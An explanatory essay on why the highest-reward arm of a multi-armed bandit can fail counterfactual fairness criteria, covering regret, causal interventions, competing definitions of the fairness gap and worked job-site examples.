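# Fairness versus reward maximisation: why the best arm may be unfair under counterfactual criteria

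## Bandits, causal models and counterfactual fairness

Reward and fairness are two aims for systems that repeatedly make the same kind of decision about people, such as a search engine choosing advertisements or a clinic choosing treatments. The operator usually wants the option with the highest average reward, and computer scientists call the search for it the multi-armed bandit problem. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed a separate idea for machine predictions in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group.

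Later researchers combined bandits with counterfactual fairness. Gao and Feng (2021), in *Identifying Best Fair Intervention*, look for the advertising algorithm that earns the most revenue among those whose revenue would barely change if the customers' sex were different. Huang, Zhang and Wu (2021), in *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit*, recommend items to a stream of customers under a similar restriction. Both papers are written for readers who already know what bandits and causal models are.

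### The multi-armed bandit

Bandit problems are named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic version with K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, the decision-maker picks one arm and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. The reward's distribution depends only on the arm and stays the same from round to round, but the decision-maker does not know it at the start.

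In each round, the decision-maker sees only the reward of the chosen arm. A doctor who prescribes one drug, for example, never sees how the same patient would have done on the alternative. The decision-maker therefore has to spend some rounds exploring (trying arms to learn about them) and some exploiting (using the arm that looks best so far).

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a small example to show why exploring is necessary. In a medical version, a doctor has two treatments. The first always brings partial relief, worth 1/2. The second brings full relief, worth 1, to three patients in four and no relief to the rest, so its expected reward is 3/4 and it is the best arm. Suppose the doctor tries each treatment once and then always prescribes the one with the better average so far. One time in four, the first patient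 on the second treatment gets no relief. That treatment's average is then 0, below the first treatment's 1/2, so the doctor never prescribes it again and never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake.

The usual measure of such losses is regret: the reward the decision-maker would have expected from playing the best arm in every round, minus the expected reward of the arms actually played. If μ(k) is the expected reward of arm k, and the decision-maker plays arm k_t in round t, then

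$$R(T) = T \cdot \max_k \mu(k) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(k_t).$$

The doctor who is stuck on the first treatment loses 1/4 per patient, or about 2,500 over 10,000 patients, and the total grows in proportion to T. Here, a strategy counts as learning if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In the basic problem, the benchmark for regret is the best arm, but it can also be the best arm that satisfies some constraint.

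One simple fix is to play the best-looking arm most of the time and a random arm in a small share of rounds. With the share tuned well, regret grows roughly as K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). A better method, upper confidence bound (UCB), keeps an interval of plausible values for each arm's expected reward and plays the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. If that arm is good, playing it adds little regret. If it is not, its interval must have been wide, and playing it narrows the interval, so the same error cannot recur very often. Foster and Rakhlin prove that UCB's regret grows roughly as the square root of K × T, and that no strategy can improve on this rate in the worst case. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret for two arms and 10,000 rounds is about 140 with UCB and about 585 with the random-share method.

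In many applications the decision-maker also learns something about the person, called the context, before choosing an arm. A news site may know a visitor's location, and a doctor knows the patient's history. The best arm may then differ between contexts, so the goal becomes finding a good policy, a rule that assigns an arm to each context. The context can include a sensitive attribute such as sex, as it does in the customer profiles of Huang and colleagues.

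Regret counts the reward lost in every round, including rounds spent on learning, but sometimes only the final choice matters. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a drug trial for a severe disease with a test of face creams. A wrong treatment harms patients during the drug trial, so every round matters. The cream company cares only about the product it finally sells. Its loss is the "simple regret", the expected reward of the best arm minus that of the arm it recommends at the end.

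In the long run, a strategy cannot achieve both very low cumulative regret and very low simple regret. For problems with three or more arms, Bubeck and colleagues prove that the smaller the cumulative regret a strategy guarantees, the larger its simple regret may have to be. A strategy with very low cumulative regret tries each weak-looking arm only about log T times, so it gathers little evidence about them. Playing all arms equally often loses reward along the way but makes the simple regret fall exponentially fast. In short or moderate runs, however, the strategy with low cumulative regret can also have the lower simple regret. The fairness papers differ in the same way. Gao and Feng aim to identify one algorithm within a fixed budget, whereas Huang and colleagues aim to earn reward while they learn.

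### Causal graphs and interventions

An arm's expected reward is the average reward it would yield if chosen, and past records can be a poor guide to it. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, cite a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly sent patients with small stones, which are easier to treat, to the less invasive procedure, and this raised its overall success rate.

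A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable that others influence, an equation that gives its value from its direct causes. In the model's graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause (a "parent") to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The knob sets the gas level, from 0 to 3. The flame level equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the knob at 3 and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done.

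A hard intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. For example, someone might pour kerosene into the grill and light it, so that the flame is low whatever the knob's position. In the model, this replaces the flame's equation with "flame = 1" and removes the arrows into it, while the other equations stay the same. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level remains at 3 because an intervention affects only variables downstream of it.

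A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes but leaves it dependent on them. For example, if a burner is replaced with one that never burns higher than medium, the flame still depends on the gas and the igniter but responds to them differently. In *Identifying Best Interventions through Online Importance Sampling*, Sen, Shanmugam and colleagues (2017) define a soft intervention on a variable V with parents pa(V) as replacing the conditional distribution P(V | pa(V)) with another one. A hard intervention is the extreme case in which V takes a single value with certainty.

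Replacing one algorithm with another is a soft intervention of this kind. In the advertising system that Bottou and colleagues model, a user's query determines which ads are eligible, and a scoring algorithm estimates how likely the user is to click on each. The scores and the advertisers' bids determine which ads appear and at what price, and the clicks and prices determine revenue. Swapping the scoring algorithm changes how scores depend on queries and ads, but the equations for users' intentions, the auction rules and how users click on the ads they see stay the same.

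Suppose the company has K candidate scoring algorithms. Algorithm i sets the conditional distribution of the score V to Pᵢ(V | pa(V)). Each algorithm also has an expected revenue, which the company can learn only by running the system, because the path from score to revenue is long and partly unknown. As Sen and colleagues point out, this makes the K algorithms, which are soft interventions on V, the K arms of a bandit. In a toy case with known payoffs, one ad earns 2 cents per view and another earns 1 cent. The first algorithm puts the better-paying ad on top 80% of the time, and the second does so 50% of the time. Their expected rewards are 1.8 and 1.5 cents, so the first algorithm is the best arm.

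Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to the policy itself. In their graph, the customer's features are parents of the recommended item, so each update to the recommendation rule is a new soft intervention on the item.

### Counterfactuals

An intervention concerns what would happen if someone changed a variable, while a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case, given what has been observed about it. An insurance example from Kusner and colleagues shows the difference. Let A be a driver's race, coded 0 or 1 (in this part, A stands for the sensitive attribute, not an arm). Let U be the driver's unobserved aggressiveness and X the driver's preference for red cars. In the simplest version, X = A + U and the accident rate is Y = U. Drivers in group 1 therefore like red cars more, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than drivers in group 0.

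Take a driver from group 1 with X = 3. What would X have been had the driver belonged to group 0? The answer takes three steps:

1. Abduction: use the evidence to work out the unobserved background. Here U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Action: replace the value of the attribute, setting A = 0.
3. Prediction: solve the equations again with the same background. Now X = 0 + 2 = 2.

So the driver would have liked red cars less but driven just as aggressively. If the evidence does not determine U exactly, the first step gives a probability distribution for U and the last step gives one for X.

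A plain intervention would skip the first step. Setting A = 0 for everybody gives the average taste for red cars in a population where all drivers belong to group 0, without using this driver's own score. Such averages can hide discrimination against individuals. As Kusner and colleagues note, a system could discriminate strongly against half of the individuals and strongly in favour of the other half, and the average effect of the attribute would still be zero.

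Comparing two drivers of different races who have the same X is not enough either. A driver from group 0 with X = 3 must have U = 3, and is therefore more aggressive than the driver from group 1, which is the difference that matters for accidents.

Counterfactuals need stronger assumptions because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even experimental data, and they can give different answers about what would have happened to an individual. Kusner and colleagues accept this and treat the parts of a model that no data can test as conjectures, open to revision.

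### The 2017 definition

Let Ŷ be the prediction or decision that an algorithm produces, and let X now stand for all of a person's observed traits other than the sensitive attribute A. Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with traits x and attribute a,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible output y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. The subscript A ← a′ means "had A been a′". Both sides have the same condition after the bar, because both concern the same person, about whom the evidence is what it is. The left side is the distribution of outputs as things are, and the right side is the distribution had the attribute been different.

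The survey *Causal Machine Learning (2022)* describes this counterfactual as changing the attribute with everything else remaining equal, which is easy to misread. Only the things that the attribute does not influence stay fixed. The driver's taste for red cars changes, because race is one of its causes in the model.

The oldest remedy, leaving the attribute out of the inputs, does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. An insurer who predicts accidents from X alone will find X useful, since aggressive drivers do like red cars. If the two groups are equally large and U has variance 1, the best linear prediction rises by 0.8 for each unit of X. For the driver above, belonging to group 0 would have lowered X by one unit and the predicted accident rate by 0.8, though the driving would have been identical. The prediction is therefore counterfactually unfair even though it does not use race as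 an input. An insurer who uses both inputs arrives at the formula X − A, which equals U. Subtracting A cancels the influence of race on X, so the prediction does not change when race changes. This result depends on the causal structure. If race also affected recorded accidents directly, a regression on both inputs would not be counterfactually fair. A safer general approach is to predict only from variables that the attribute does not influence, whether observed or inferred.

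Another common standard, demographic parity, requires that the same share of each group receive a given decision. The "80% rule", a US guideline for spotting possible employment discrimination, is based on a similar idea. Because parity compares groups, it can hold even when every individual's decision depends on their group. Suppose that half of the applicants of each sex studied law and half studied economics, and that an employer hires only the men who studied law and the women who studied economics. The employer hires half of the applicants of each sex, but if sex does not influence what people study, every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different.

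Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity coincide in some models. The formula X − A satisfies both, since U has the same distribution in each group. Kusner and colleagues show that parity follows whenever the observed data fully determine the background variables that the prediction uses and those variables are independent of the attribute. When the data leave the background variables uncertain, parity need not follow. Researchers later disputed how much the two standards differ in general, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues that they are not equivalent.

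The 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness concerns the algorithm's output. The arms of a bandit differ in their reward, so Gao and Feng, like Huang and colleagues, apply the counterfactual comparison to the reward instead, and measure how much the expected reward would change if only the sensitive attribute were different.

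## How the arm with the highest reward can fail a counterfactual test

Fairness and reward do not always conflict. In 2016, Joseph and colleagues proposed a rule that a decision-maker must never favour a worse arm over a better one, and always playing the best arm satisfies it. Gao and Feng note that under their own criterion, the arm with the highest reward can be unfair. In their example, an advertising algorithm earns a lot from male customers and little from female ones, but could still earn more in total than every alternative.

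### The gap and the tolerance

Let S be the sensitive attribute, with two possible values s and s′, and let Y be the reward. For each arm i, Gao and Feng take the people whose attribute is s. They compare the average reward from these people with the average reward from the same people had their attribute been s′:

$$\zeta_i^{s',s} = \mathbb{E}_i[Y_{S \leftarrow s'} \mid S = s] - \mathbb{E}_i[Y \mid S = s].$$

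The arm is fair if the sizes of this gap and the gap in the other direction, which starts from the people whose attribute is s′, are both below the tolerance τ. The two gaps can differ in size if the groups differ for reasons unrelated to the attribute. For example, changing sex might matter much more for the kind of customer common among the men than for the kind common among the women. Only the size of each gap matters, so an advantage for either group counts against the arm.

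In Gao and Feng's main example, the reward is the platform's revenue. A customer who brings in more revenue has not necessarily gained anything, so we need a further argument to show that a revenue gap is unfair to the customers who bring in less. Gao and Feng give a commercial argument that groups the platform serves badly may lose interest and leave. Whether a gap is unfair is a simpler question when the reward is something people want for themselves, such as a cure or a job.

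### A worked example

Suppose a job site must choose one ranking algorithm for all its users, half of whom are men and half women. The reward is 1 if a user finds a job worth applying for and 0 otherwise, so an arm's expected reward is the share of users who find one. The tolerance is 0.05. Because nothing in the site's causal model influences sex, the counterfactual gap equals the difference between the men's and the women's average rewards.

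| Arm | Men | Women | Expected reward | Counterfactual gap | Fair at τ = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.25 | No |
| B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.04 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| D | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.60 | No |

If the site can choose among A, B and C, the best arm is A and the best fair arm is B. The price of fairness is 0.775 − 0.62 = 0.155, so about 15 or 16 fewer users in every hundred find a job with B. A common objection to such constraints is that they can rule out an arm like A, which is better than B for both women and men.

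Now suppose the choice is among B, C and D. The best arm is D and the best fair arm is still B, but the price of fairness is only 0.03. D is much worse than B for women (0.35 against 0.60), but a larger gain for men (0.95 against 0.64) more than offsets this. The constraint therefore protects women from a large loss while lowering the average reward only slightly.

The size of each group affects the expected reward but not the gap. If 80% of users were men, D's expected reward would be 0.83 and B's would be 0.632, so the expected reward given up for fairness would rise from 0.03 to almost 0.2. D has the highest expected reward of the three arms whenever men make up more than about 45% of users. Gao and Feng worry about arms that favour a majority, and a majority does carry more weight in the average.

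### The argument

The general argument has three premises:

1. An arm's expected reward is an average over all the people it affects.
2. Its counterfactual gap is the difference between the expected rewards of the same person or group under two values of the attribute.
3. The average does not determine the difference.

The arm with the largest average reward can therefore have a gap above the tolerance. The first two premises follow from the definitions, so only the third still needs to be justified.

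When the two groups are equal in size, the third premise follows from arithmetic. An arm with expected reward m and gap d gives one group m + d/2 and the other m − d/2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap can be any size that keeps both values in that range. An arm with A's expected reward of 0.775 could therefore have any gap from 0 to 0.45. The expected reward tightly limits the gap only when it is close to 0 or 1. For example, an arm with an expected reward of 0.975 or more cannot have a gap above 0.05.

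The same holds when the comparison concerns one kind of person instead of two groups. Huh, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness*, construct two situations, each with two actions and a fairness tolerance of 1/8. In both, the first action has an expected reward of 3/4 and the second has 1/2. Changing the sensitive attribute never affects the second action's reward. In one situation it does not affect the first action's reward either, so the first action is both best and fair. In the other, it would cut the first action's expected reward from 3/4 to 1/8. That gap of 5/8 exceeds the tolerance, so the second action is the best fair one, and its expected reward is lower by 1/4. The actual rewards are identical in the two situations, so a learner cannot tell from them whether the best action is fair.

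The best arm can be unfair, but how often it is depends on the arms, the people and the tolerance. Simulations suggest that the conflict is easy to produce. Huang and colleagues ran three algorithms that ignored fairness on an email-advertising task with 5,000 rounds. At a tolerance of 0.1, the standard UCB algorithm made 3,030 recommendations with too large a gap, and D-UCB, a variant that uses the causal graph to find good arms faster, made 3,473. The counts were 482 and 739 at a tolerance of 0.3, and 18 and 47 at 0.5. D-UCB had lower regret than UCB, so it was better at finding reward, but it was less fair at all three tolerances. This suggests that much of the unfairness came from high-reward arms rather than from mistakes during exploration.

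Two other groups found something similar. In *Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints*, Chen, Tian and Quinn (2025) tested an algorithm that identified high-reward actions but often violated the fairness constraint. When they counted the reward from unfair actions as zero, the algorithm's losses grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Huh and colleagues measured regret against the best fair action, and it was negative for some algorithms because they chose unfair actions that earned more. In all three papers the researchers wrote the reward functions themselves, so the simulations show how the conflict arises but not how common it is in deployed systems.

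### Fair decisions and fair outcomes

The 2017 definition by Kusner and colleagues is a standard of decision fairness because it concerns the algorithm's output. The criteria used by Gao and Feng, by Huang and colleagues, and by Chen and colleagues are standards of outcome fairness because they compare rewards. Chen and colleagues also distinguish building fair predictors from designing fair decision policies, and describe their work as the latter.

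Either kind of fairness can hold without the other. If the job site runs algorithm A for everyone, the choice of arm is fair because it doesn't depend on a user's sex, but men's expected reward is 0.25 higher than women's. A similar gap arises when a clinic gives everyone a drug that works less well for women. If the site instead runs B for men and A for women, the expected rewards are 0.64 for men and 0.65 for women, well within the tolerance, but the choice of algorithm depends entirely on sex.

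Under decision fairness, if the site runs one arm for everybody, the choice of arm is fair by definition, so the best single arm always passes. A conflict arises only if the site can get a higher expected reward by using sex to choose the arm. With all four arms available, the rule with the highest expected reward, 0.80, is to run D for men and A for women. The best rule that ignores sex is to run A for everyone, which has an expected reward of 0.775. Decision fairness therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.025 here, whereas outcome fairness lowers it by 0.155 if the site has to run one arm for everybody.

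The appropriate kind of fairness depends partly on what the decision-maker is responsible for. Outcome fairness can require an operator to make up for differences that arise outside its system, such as employers replying less often to women, and some people will think this is too much to require. But Gao and Feng's commercial argument is about outcomes. A group that gets little from a platform has a reason to leave, even if the platform made all its choices without regard to sex.

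Whether an arm passes the test also depends on what counts as the decision. A single algorithm may show men and women different advertisements because they type different queries. The choice of advertisement then depends on sex, even though the choice of algorithm does not.

### Three definitions of the gap

The three papers that measure the gap in reward define it differently. Gao and Feng average over everyone with a given value of the attribute and describe this as a group-level measure.

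Huang and colleagues work with one customer at a time. Let x be the customer's features, R the reward and π the policy that picks an item. The gap is

$$\Delta_\pi = \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, s^+) \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, s^-) \mid x],$$

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the two values of the attribute. The policy is fair to this customer if the size of the gap is at most τ. In their calculation, the policy picks an item using the customer's actual features, and only the reward is then recomputed for each value of the attribute.

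Chen and colleagues use recruitment as their main example. Applicants arrive one by one, and an employer makes a decision d about each. The employer knows the attribute and two sets of features. Those in w have unobserved causes in common with the attribute, and the attribute itself influences those in m, which might include an applicant's work history. The gap is

$$\Delta_d = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(d), do(s), w, m] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(d), do(s'), w, m],$$

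where do(·) stands for a hard intervention. Its size must again be at most τ.

Chen and colleagues also classify this effect as a conditional average treatment effect, which is the average effect of the attribute, viewed as if it were a medical treatment, among people with the same features. They classify the 2017 criterion as an "effect of treatment on the treated", which is the average effect among people who actually have a given value of the attribute. That term fits Gao and Feng's gap exactly, but the 2017 definition is narrower because it also conditions on the person's observed traits.

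| Definition | Averages over | Holds fixed when the attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and Feng | Everyone with attribute s | Whatever the attribute does not influence |
| Huang and colleagues | Customers with features x | The recommended item |
| Chen and colleagues | People with features w and m | The decision, w and m |

These differences can change whether a policy counts as fair. For example, one rule runs B for men and A for women. Under Gao and Feng's definition, a woman who had been a man would have got algorithm B and an expected reward of 0.64 instead of 0.65. The gap is only 0.01, so the rule is fair. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, she would still have got algorithm A as a man. If A's rewards depend only on sex, her expected reward would then have been 0.90, a gap of 0.25, so the rule is unfair to her. Chen and colleagues' definition gives the same result because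 it also holds the decision fixed.

Because the test holds the arm fixed, it doesn't by itself stop the site from running B for men and C for women. Both pass, with gaps of 0.04 and 0, but men get 0.64 and women get 0.50. If everyone gets the best arm that passes, the gap between a man and a woman who are otherwise alike is at most τ. The woman's arm also passes for the man, and it would give him at most τ less than it gives her. His own arm is at least as good for him, so he gets at most τ less than she does. The same reasoning applies in the other direction. An algorithm that is still learning which arms are good has no such guarantee.

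The result also depends on how m is treated. Suppose women do worse with an algorithm only because of gaps in their work history, and the model includes an effect of sex on those gaps. Chen and colleagues would find no counterfactual gap because they compare men and women with the same work history, while Gao and Feng would count the whole difference.

### Averages that hide individual gaps

Kusner and colleagues noted that discrimination in favour of some individuals can cancel out discrimination against others. This cancellation can also change which arm of a bandit counts as the best fair one.

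Suppose that the job site has a fifth algorithm, E. Half of the men and half of the women want day shifts, and the others want evening shifts. Sex has no influence on which they want. The expected rewards under E are:

| Users | Men | Women | Effect of being a man instead of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want day shifts | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.3 |
| Want evening shifts | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.3 |
| Group average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

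E is fair under Gao and Feng's definition at any tolerance above zero. Its expected reward of 0.65 is also higher than B's 0.62, so E would replace B as the best fair arm. Yet each user would have gained or lost 0.3 if they had been of the other sex, which is six times the tolerance. If the site records which shifts people want, E fails under Huang and colleagues' definition because the gap is 0.3 for every user. B then remains the best fair arm, provided its own gap is within the tolerance for both kinds of user.

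Huang and colleagues' definition can also miss the problem if the site does not record shift preferences. They call their criterion individual fairness, but the gap is still an average over all customers with the same recorded features. More detailed records bring this average closer to an individual's own gap.

An algorithm designed for fairness between groups can still leave gaps that are too large for many individuals. Huang and colleagues ran an earlier algorithm of this kind, Fair-LinUCB, on a combination of public datasets of people and videos. Of its 5,000 recommendations, 2,053 exceeded the allowed gap for the individual customer at a tolerance of 0.1, and 602 did at 0.3. The experiment does not test Gao and Feng's definition, because Fair-LinUCB enforces a correlation-based standard and theirs is causal.

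Gao and Feng sometimes claim more than a group average can support. In an experiment with a model of liver disease, they treat sex as the sensitive attribute and set the tolerance at 0.2. They say the constraint ensures that each customer's reward would be almost the same if the customer were of the other sex. E passes their test, but none of its users would get almost the same reward if they were of the other sex.

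### When the gap is a difference in group averages

Gao and Feng assume that S has no parents in the causal graph. They consider this natural, since outside factors do not determine most sensitive attributes, such as race and gender. Suppose also that there is no confounding, meaning that no hidden factor is linked to both the attribute and the reward. The counterfactual gap then simplifies in two steps:

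$$\mathbb{E}_i[Y_{S \leftarrow s'} \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}_i[Y_{S \leftarrow s'} \mid S = s'] = \mathbb{E}_i[Y \mid S = s'].$$

The first equality holds because the two groups have the same mix of background characteristics. If both groups had the attribute value s′, they would therefore have the same average reward. The second holds because the people on whom it conditions already have the value s′, so "had S been s′" describes their actual situation. Substituting this into the definition gives

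$$\zeta_i^{s',s} = \mathbb{E}_i[Y \mid S = s'] - \mathbb{E}_i[Y \mid S = s],$$

which is the observed difference in average reward between the groups. The gap in the other direction is the same number with the opposite sign, so checking both directions adds nothing.

Gao and Feng's method for the gap estimates the same quantity. They reweight one group's records so that the variables directly influenced by sex, such as users' queries, have the other group's distribution. Because sex has no causes in the model, the reweighted average estimates the other group's ordinary average. Reweighting lets the platform reuse data, but with enough records from both groups it could subtract one average from the other instead.

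In this setting, Gao and Feng's criterion is a version of demographic parity that requires the groups' average rewards to differ by less than τ. The test doesn't require working out what would have happened to any particular person. Calling it counterfactual is not wrong, since the gap is still the average of a counterfactual quantity, but the name suggests that the test protects individuals, which it does not.

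*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) treats counterfactual fairness and demographic parity as essentially the same. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* replies that, for any predictor that satisfies parity, one can construct a causal model that fits the data and under which the predictor is counterfactually unfair.

Algorithm E illustrates the reply. If the site does not record shift preferences, its records show only that 65% of men and 65% of women find a job. These figures are consistent with every user having a 65% chance regardless of sex, but also with sex changing every user's chance by 30 percentage points. Gao and Feng's gap is zero in both cases.

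In the other direction, counterfactual fairness implies parity if there is no confounding. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for a model of university admissions with applicants' sex and department. In such a model, evidence against parity is also evidence against counterfactual fairness, but finding parity does not establish counterfactual fairness. According to *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023), the implication depends on the causal graph and can fail if a shared cause links the attribute to the information used in the prediction.

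The causal definition makes a practical difference when the sensitive attribute has causes. Suppose the attribute is a person's first language, and region affects both first language and how many jobs are available. An algorithm finds work for 80% of users in the north and 40% in the south, whatever their language. Three quarters of one language group live in the north, but only one quarter of the other. The observed averages for the two groups are therefore 0.70 and 0.50, a difference of 0.20. The counterfactual gap is zero, because changing a person's first language but not their region would not affect their chance of finding work. At a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm would fail a rule based on observed averages but satisfy Gao and Feng's definition.

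## What it means to change only the sensitive attribute

In the language example, the algorithm passed Gao and Feng's test because region influenced language and not the reverse. The site's records do not show which one influences the other.

Suppose instead that people settle near others who speak their language, and that nothing else links language to region. If members of the mostly northern group had grown up with the other language, a quarter of them would live in the north instead of three quarters. Their expected reward would be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.50 instead of 0.70. The counterfactual gap is now 0.20, and the algorithm fails at a tolerance of 0.05, although every record is the same as before.

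Both influences may operate at once, since a child's region can shape their language and language can shape where they later settle. The gap is then 0.4 (the difference between the regions) multiplied by how much changing people's language would change the share living in the north. The algorithm passes if that share would change by less than 12.5 percentage points. To estimate this change, the site would need other evidence, such as records of who moved and when.

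### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

*Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) divides the observed difference between two groups into three parts. A direct effect runs straight from the attribute to the outcome, as when an employer rejects applicants because they are women. An indirect effect runs through a mediator, a variable that the attribute influences and that influences the outcome. A spurious effect comes from a shared cause of the attribute and the outcome. In the language example, the difference of 0.20 is entirely spurious if region influences language, and entirely indirect if language influences region.

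Let s₀ and s₁ be the two values of the attribute, Y the outcome and W the mediators. One version of the formula, written out in full, is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s_0] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_{s_0} \mid s_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s_0]}_{\text{spurious}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_{s_0, W_{s_1}} \mid s_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{s_0} \mid s_1]}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{s_0, W_{s_1}} \mid s_1]}_{\text{direct}}.$$

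The first part compares the two groups as they would be if both had the value s₀, so that only their backgrounds differ. The second is the change from restoring the s₁ group's actual mediators, and the third is the change from restoring its actual attribute. Each part starts where the previous one ended, so the three add up to the whole difference whatever form the model's equations take.

In Zhang and Bareinboim's main example, a company hires all highly educated applicants and nobody else. Education makes people in this society less religious, so strongly that the company hires all the non-believers and none of the believers. A court that saw only the hiring records might suspect religious discrimination. But changing applicants' religion would not have changed their education, so religion has no direct or indirect effect on hiring, and the whole difference is spurious. An observed difference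 near zero can also mislead. In another of their simulations, the difference was about 0.01 because a direct and an indirect effect, each about 0.8 in size, cancelled out.

Gao and Feng's counterfactual gap is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The 2025 definition by Chen and colleagues compares people with the same mediators, so it measures only the direct effect. *A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Tian and Quinn, 2026) gives an algorithm that places separate limits on all three effects.

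A spurious effect can be harmful. Zhang and Bareinboim count it as a kind of discrimination and mention redlining, in which banks and insurers deny services to people in certain areas, and the areas differ in racial composition. The definition by Kusner and colleagues allows a predictor to use a cause of the sensitive attribute, but if that seems wrong in a particular case, they suggest reconsidering which attributes to treat as sensitive. In the language example, treating region as sensitive would produce a gap of 0.4, and the algorithm would fail. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, calls the choice of sensitive attributes a value judgement and thinks no automated procedure should make it.

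### Which paths are legitimate

Under path-specific fairness, a designer decides which causal paths from the attribute may affect a decision and forbids the rest. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with college admissions. In its model, race influences educational opportunities, which influence academic preparation, and both opportunities and preparation influence the score on an admissions test. A committee might accept the influence of race through preparation but reject the direct path from opportunities to the score, since this path may reflect coaching or cultural bias in the test.

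This committee's test is to recompute an applicant's score using the opportunities they would have had in the other group, while keeping their actual preparation. Suppose that good opportunities add 20 points through preparation and 10 through coaching, and that the college admits anyone who scores at least 65. An applicant with good opportunities scores 80. Under a full change of race, they would have had poor opportunities and scored 50, so the college would have rejected them. If only the coaching path had changed, which is the change the committee cares about, they would have scored 70 and still been admitted.

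Another committee could allow different paths. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that an affirmative action policy might permit direct consideration of race while guarding against its indirect influence through biased tests.

The same choice can decide whether the best arm is fair. Suppose half of the job site's users are men, and the site must choose between algorithms F and G. F works better for people without a career break. In the site's causal model, sex influences whether people take a career break, and nothing influences sex. 80% of men and 50% of women have not taken a break.

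| Expected reward | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| F, unbroken work history | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| F, career break | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| F, group average | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| G, everyone | 0.70 | 0.70 |

F is the best arm, with an expected reward of 0.785. Its total gap is 0.11, of which 0.02 is direct and 0.09 runs through work history. If the site judges the path through work history legitimate, only the 0.02 counts, so F passes at a tolerance of 0.05 and the fairness requirement doesn't reduce expected reward. Otherwise, F fails and the best fair arm is G, whose expected reward is 0.085 lower.

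More data would not settle which judgement is right, because people on both sides could accept every number in the table. Some will think employers have good reason to want recent experience and that the site may reflect this. Others will point out that women take more career breaks because they do more of the childcare, and will object to a site that adds to the resulting disadvantage. They disagree about the moral question of who should bear the burden of an unequal division of work.

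US employment law has to make a similar distinction. *Mind the Gap* (2024) interprets the doctrine of disparate treatment as a ban on direct effects. The broader doctrine of disparate impact may cover all three kinds of effect, but allows exceptions for "business necessity", where a variable is relevant to the business. These exceptions need not follow the boundaries between the three effects. In an example from Plecko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), using one shared cause is acceptable but using another is discriminatory, so an analyst has to split the spurious effect further.

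The choice of exceptions also affects other standards of fairness, such as predictive parity, which requires a given prediction to mean the same thing for each group. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) reports an experiment that removed from a dataset every effect not excused by business necessity, using four sets of excused variables. With no variables excused, the groups' outcomes were closest to equal, but the departure from predictive parity was largest. Excusing more variables reduced that departure but made the outcomes less equal.

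### Whether race or sex can change on its own

All of these calculations suppose that a person's race or sex could have been different. Many statisticians object that a cause must be something one could at least in principle do to a person, and that nobody can give an adult a new race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, thinks that this practical difficulty is beside the point. Her own objection concerns what race is. It can be set out in four premises:

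1. The counterfactual model detects discrimination by comparing cases that are identical except for race.
2. Race is a social status that slavery, segregation, immigration law and other institutions created. Skin colour and names are signs of that status.
3. These social relations are part of what race is. If someone changes race and holds everything else fixed, only the signs change.
4. Discrimination is wrong because of what the status means in a particular society, and the signs alone do not carry that meaning.

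If these premises are true, the effect of "race alone" is not what makes an act racially discriminatory.

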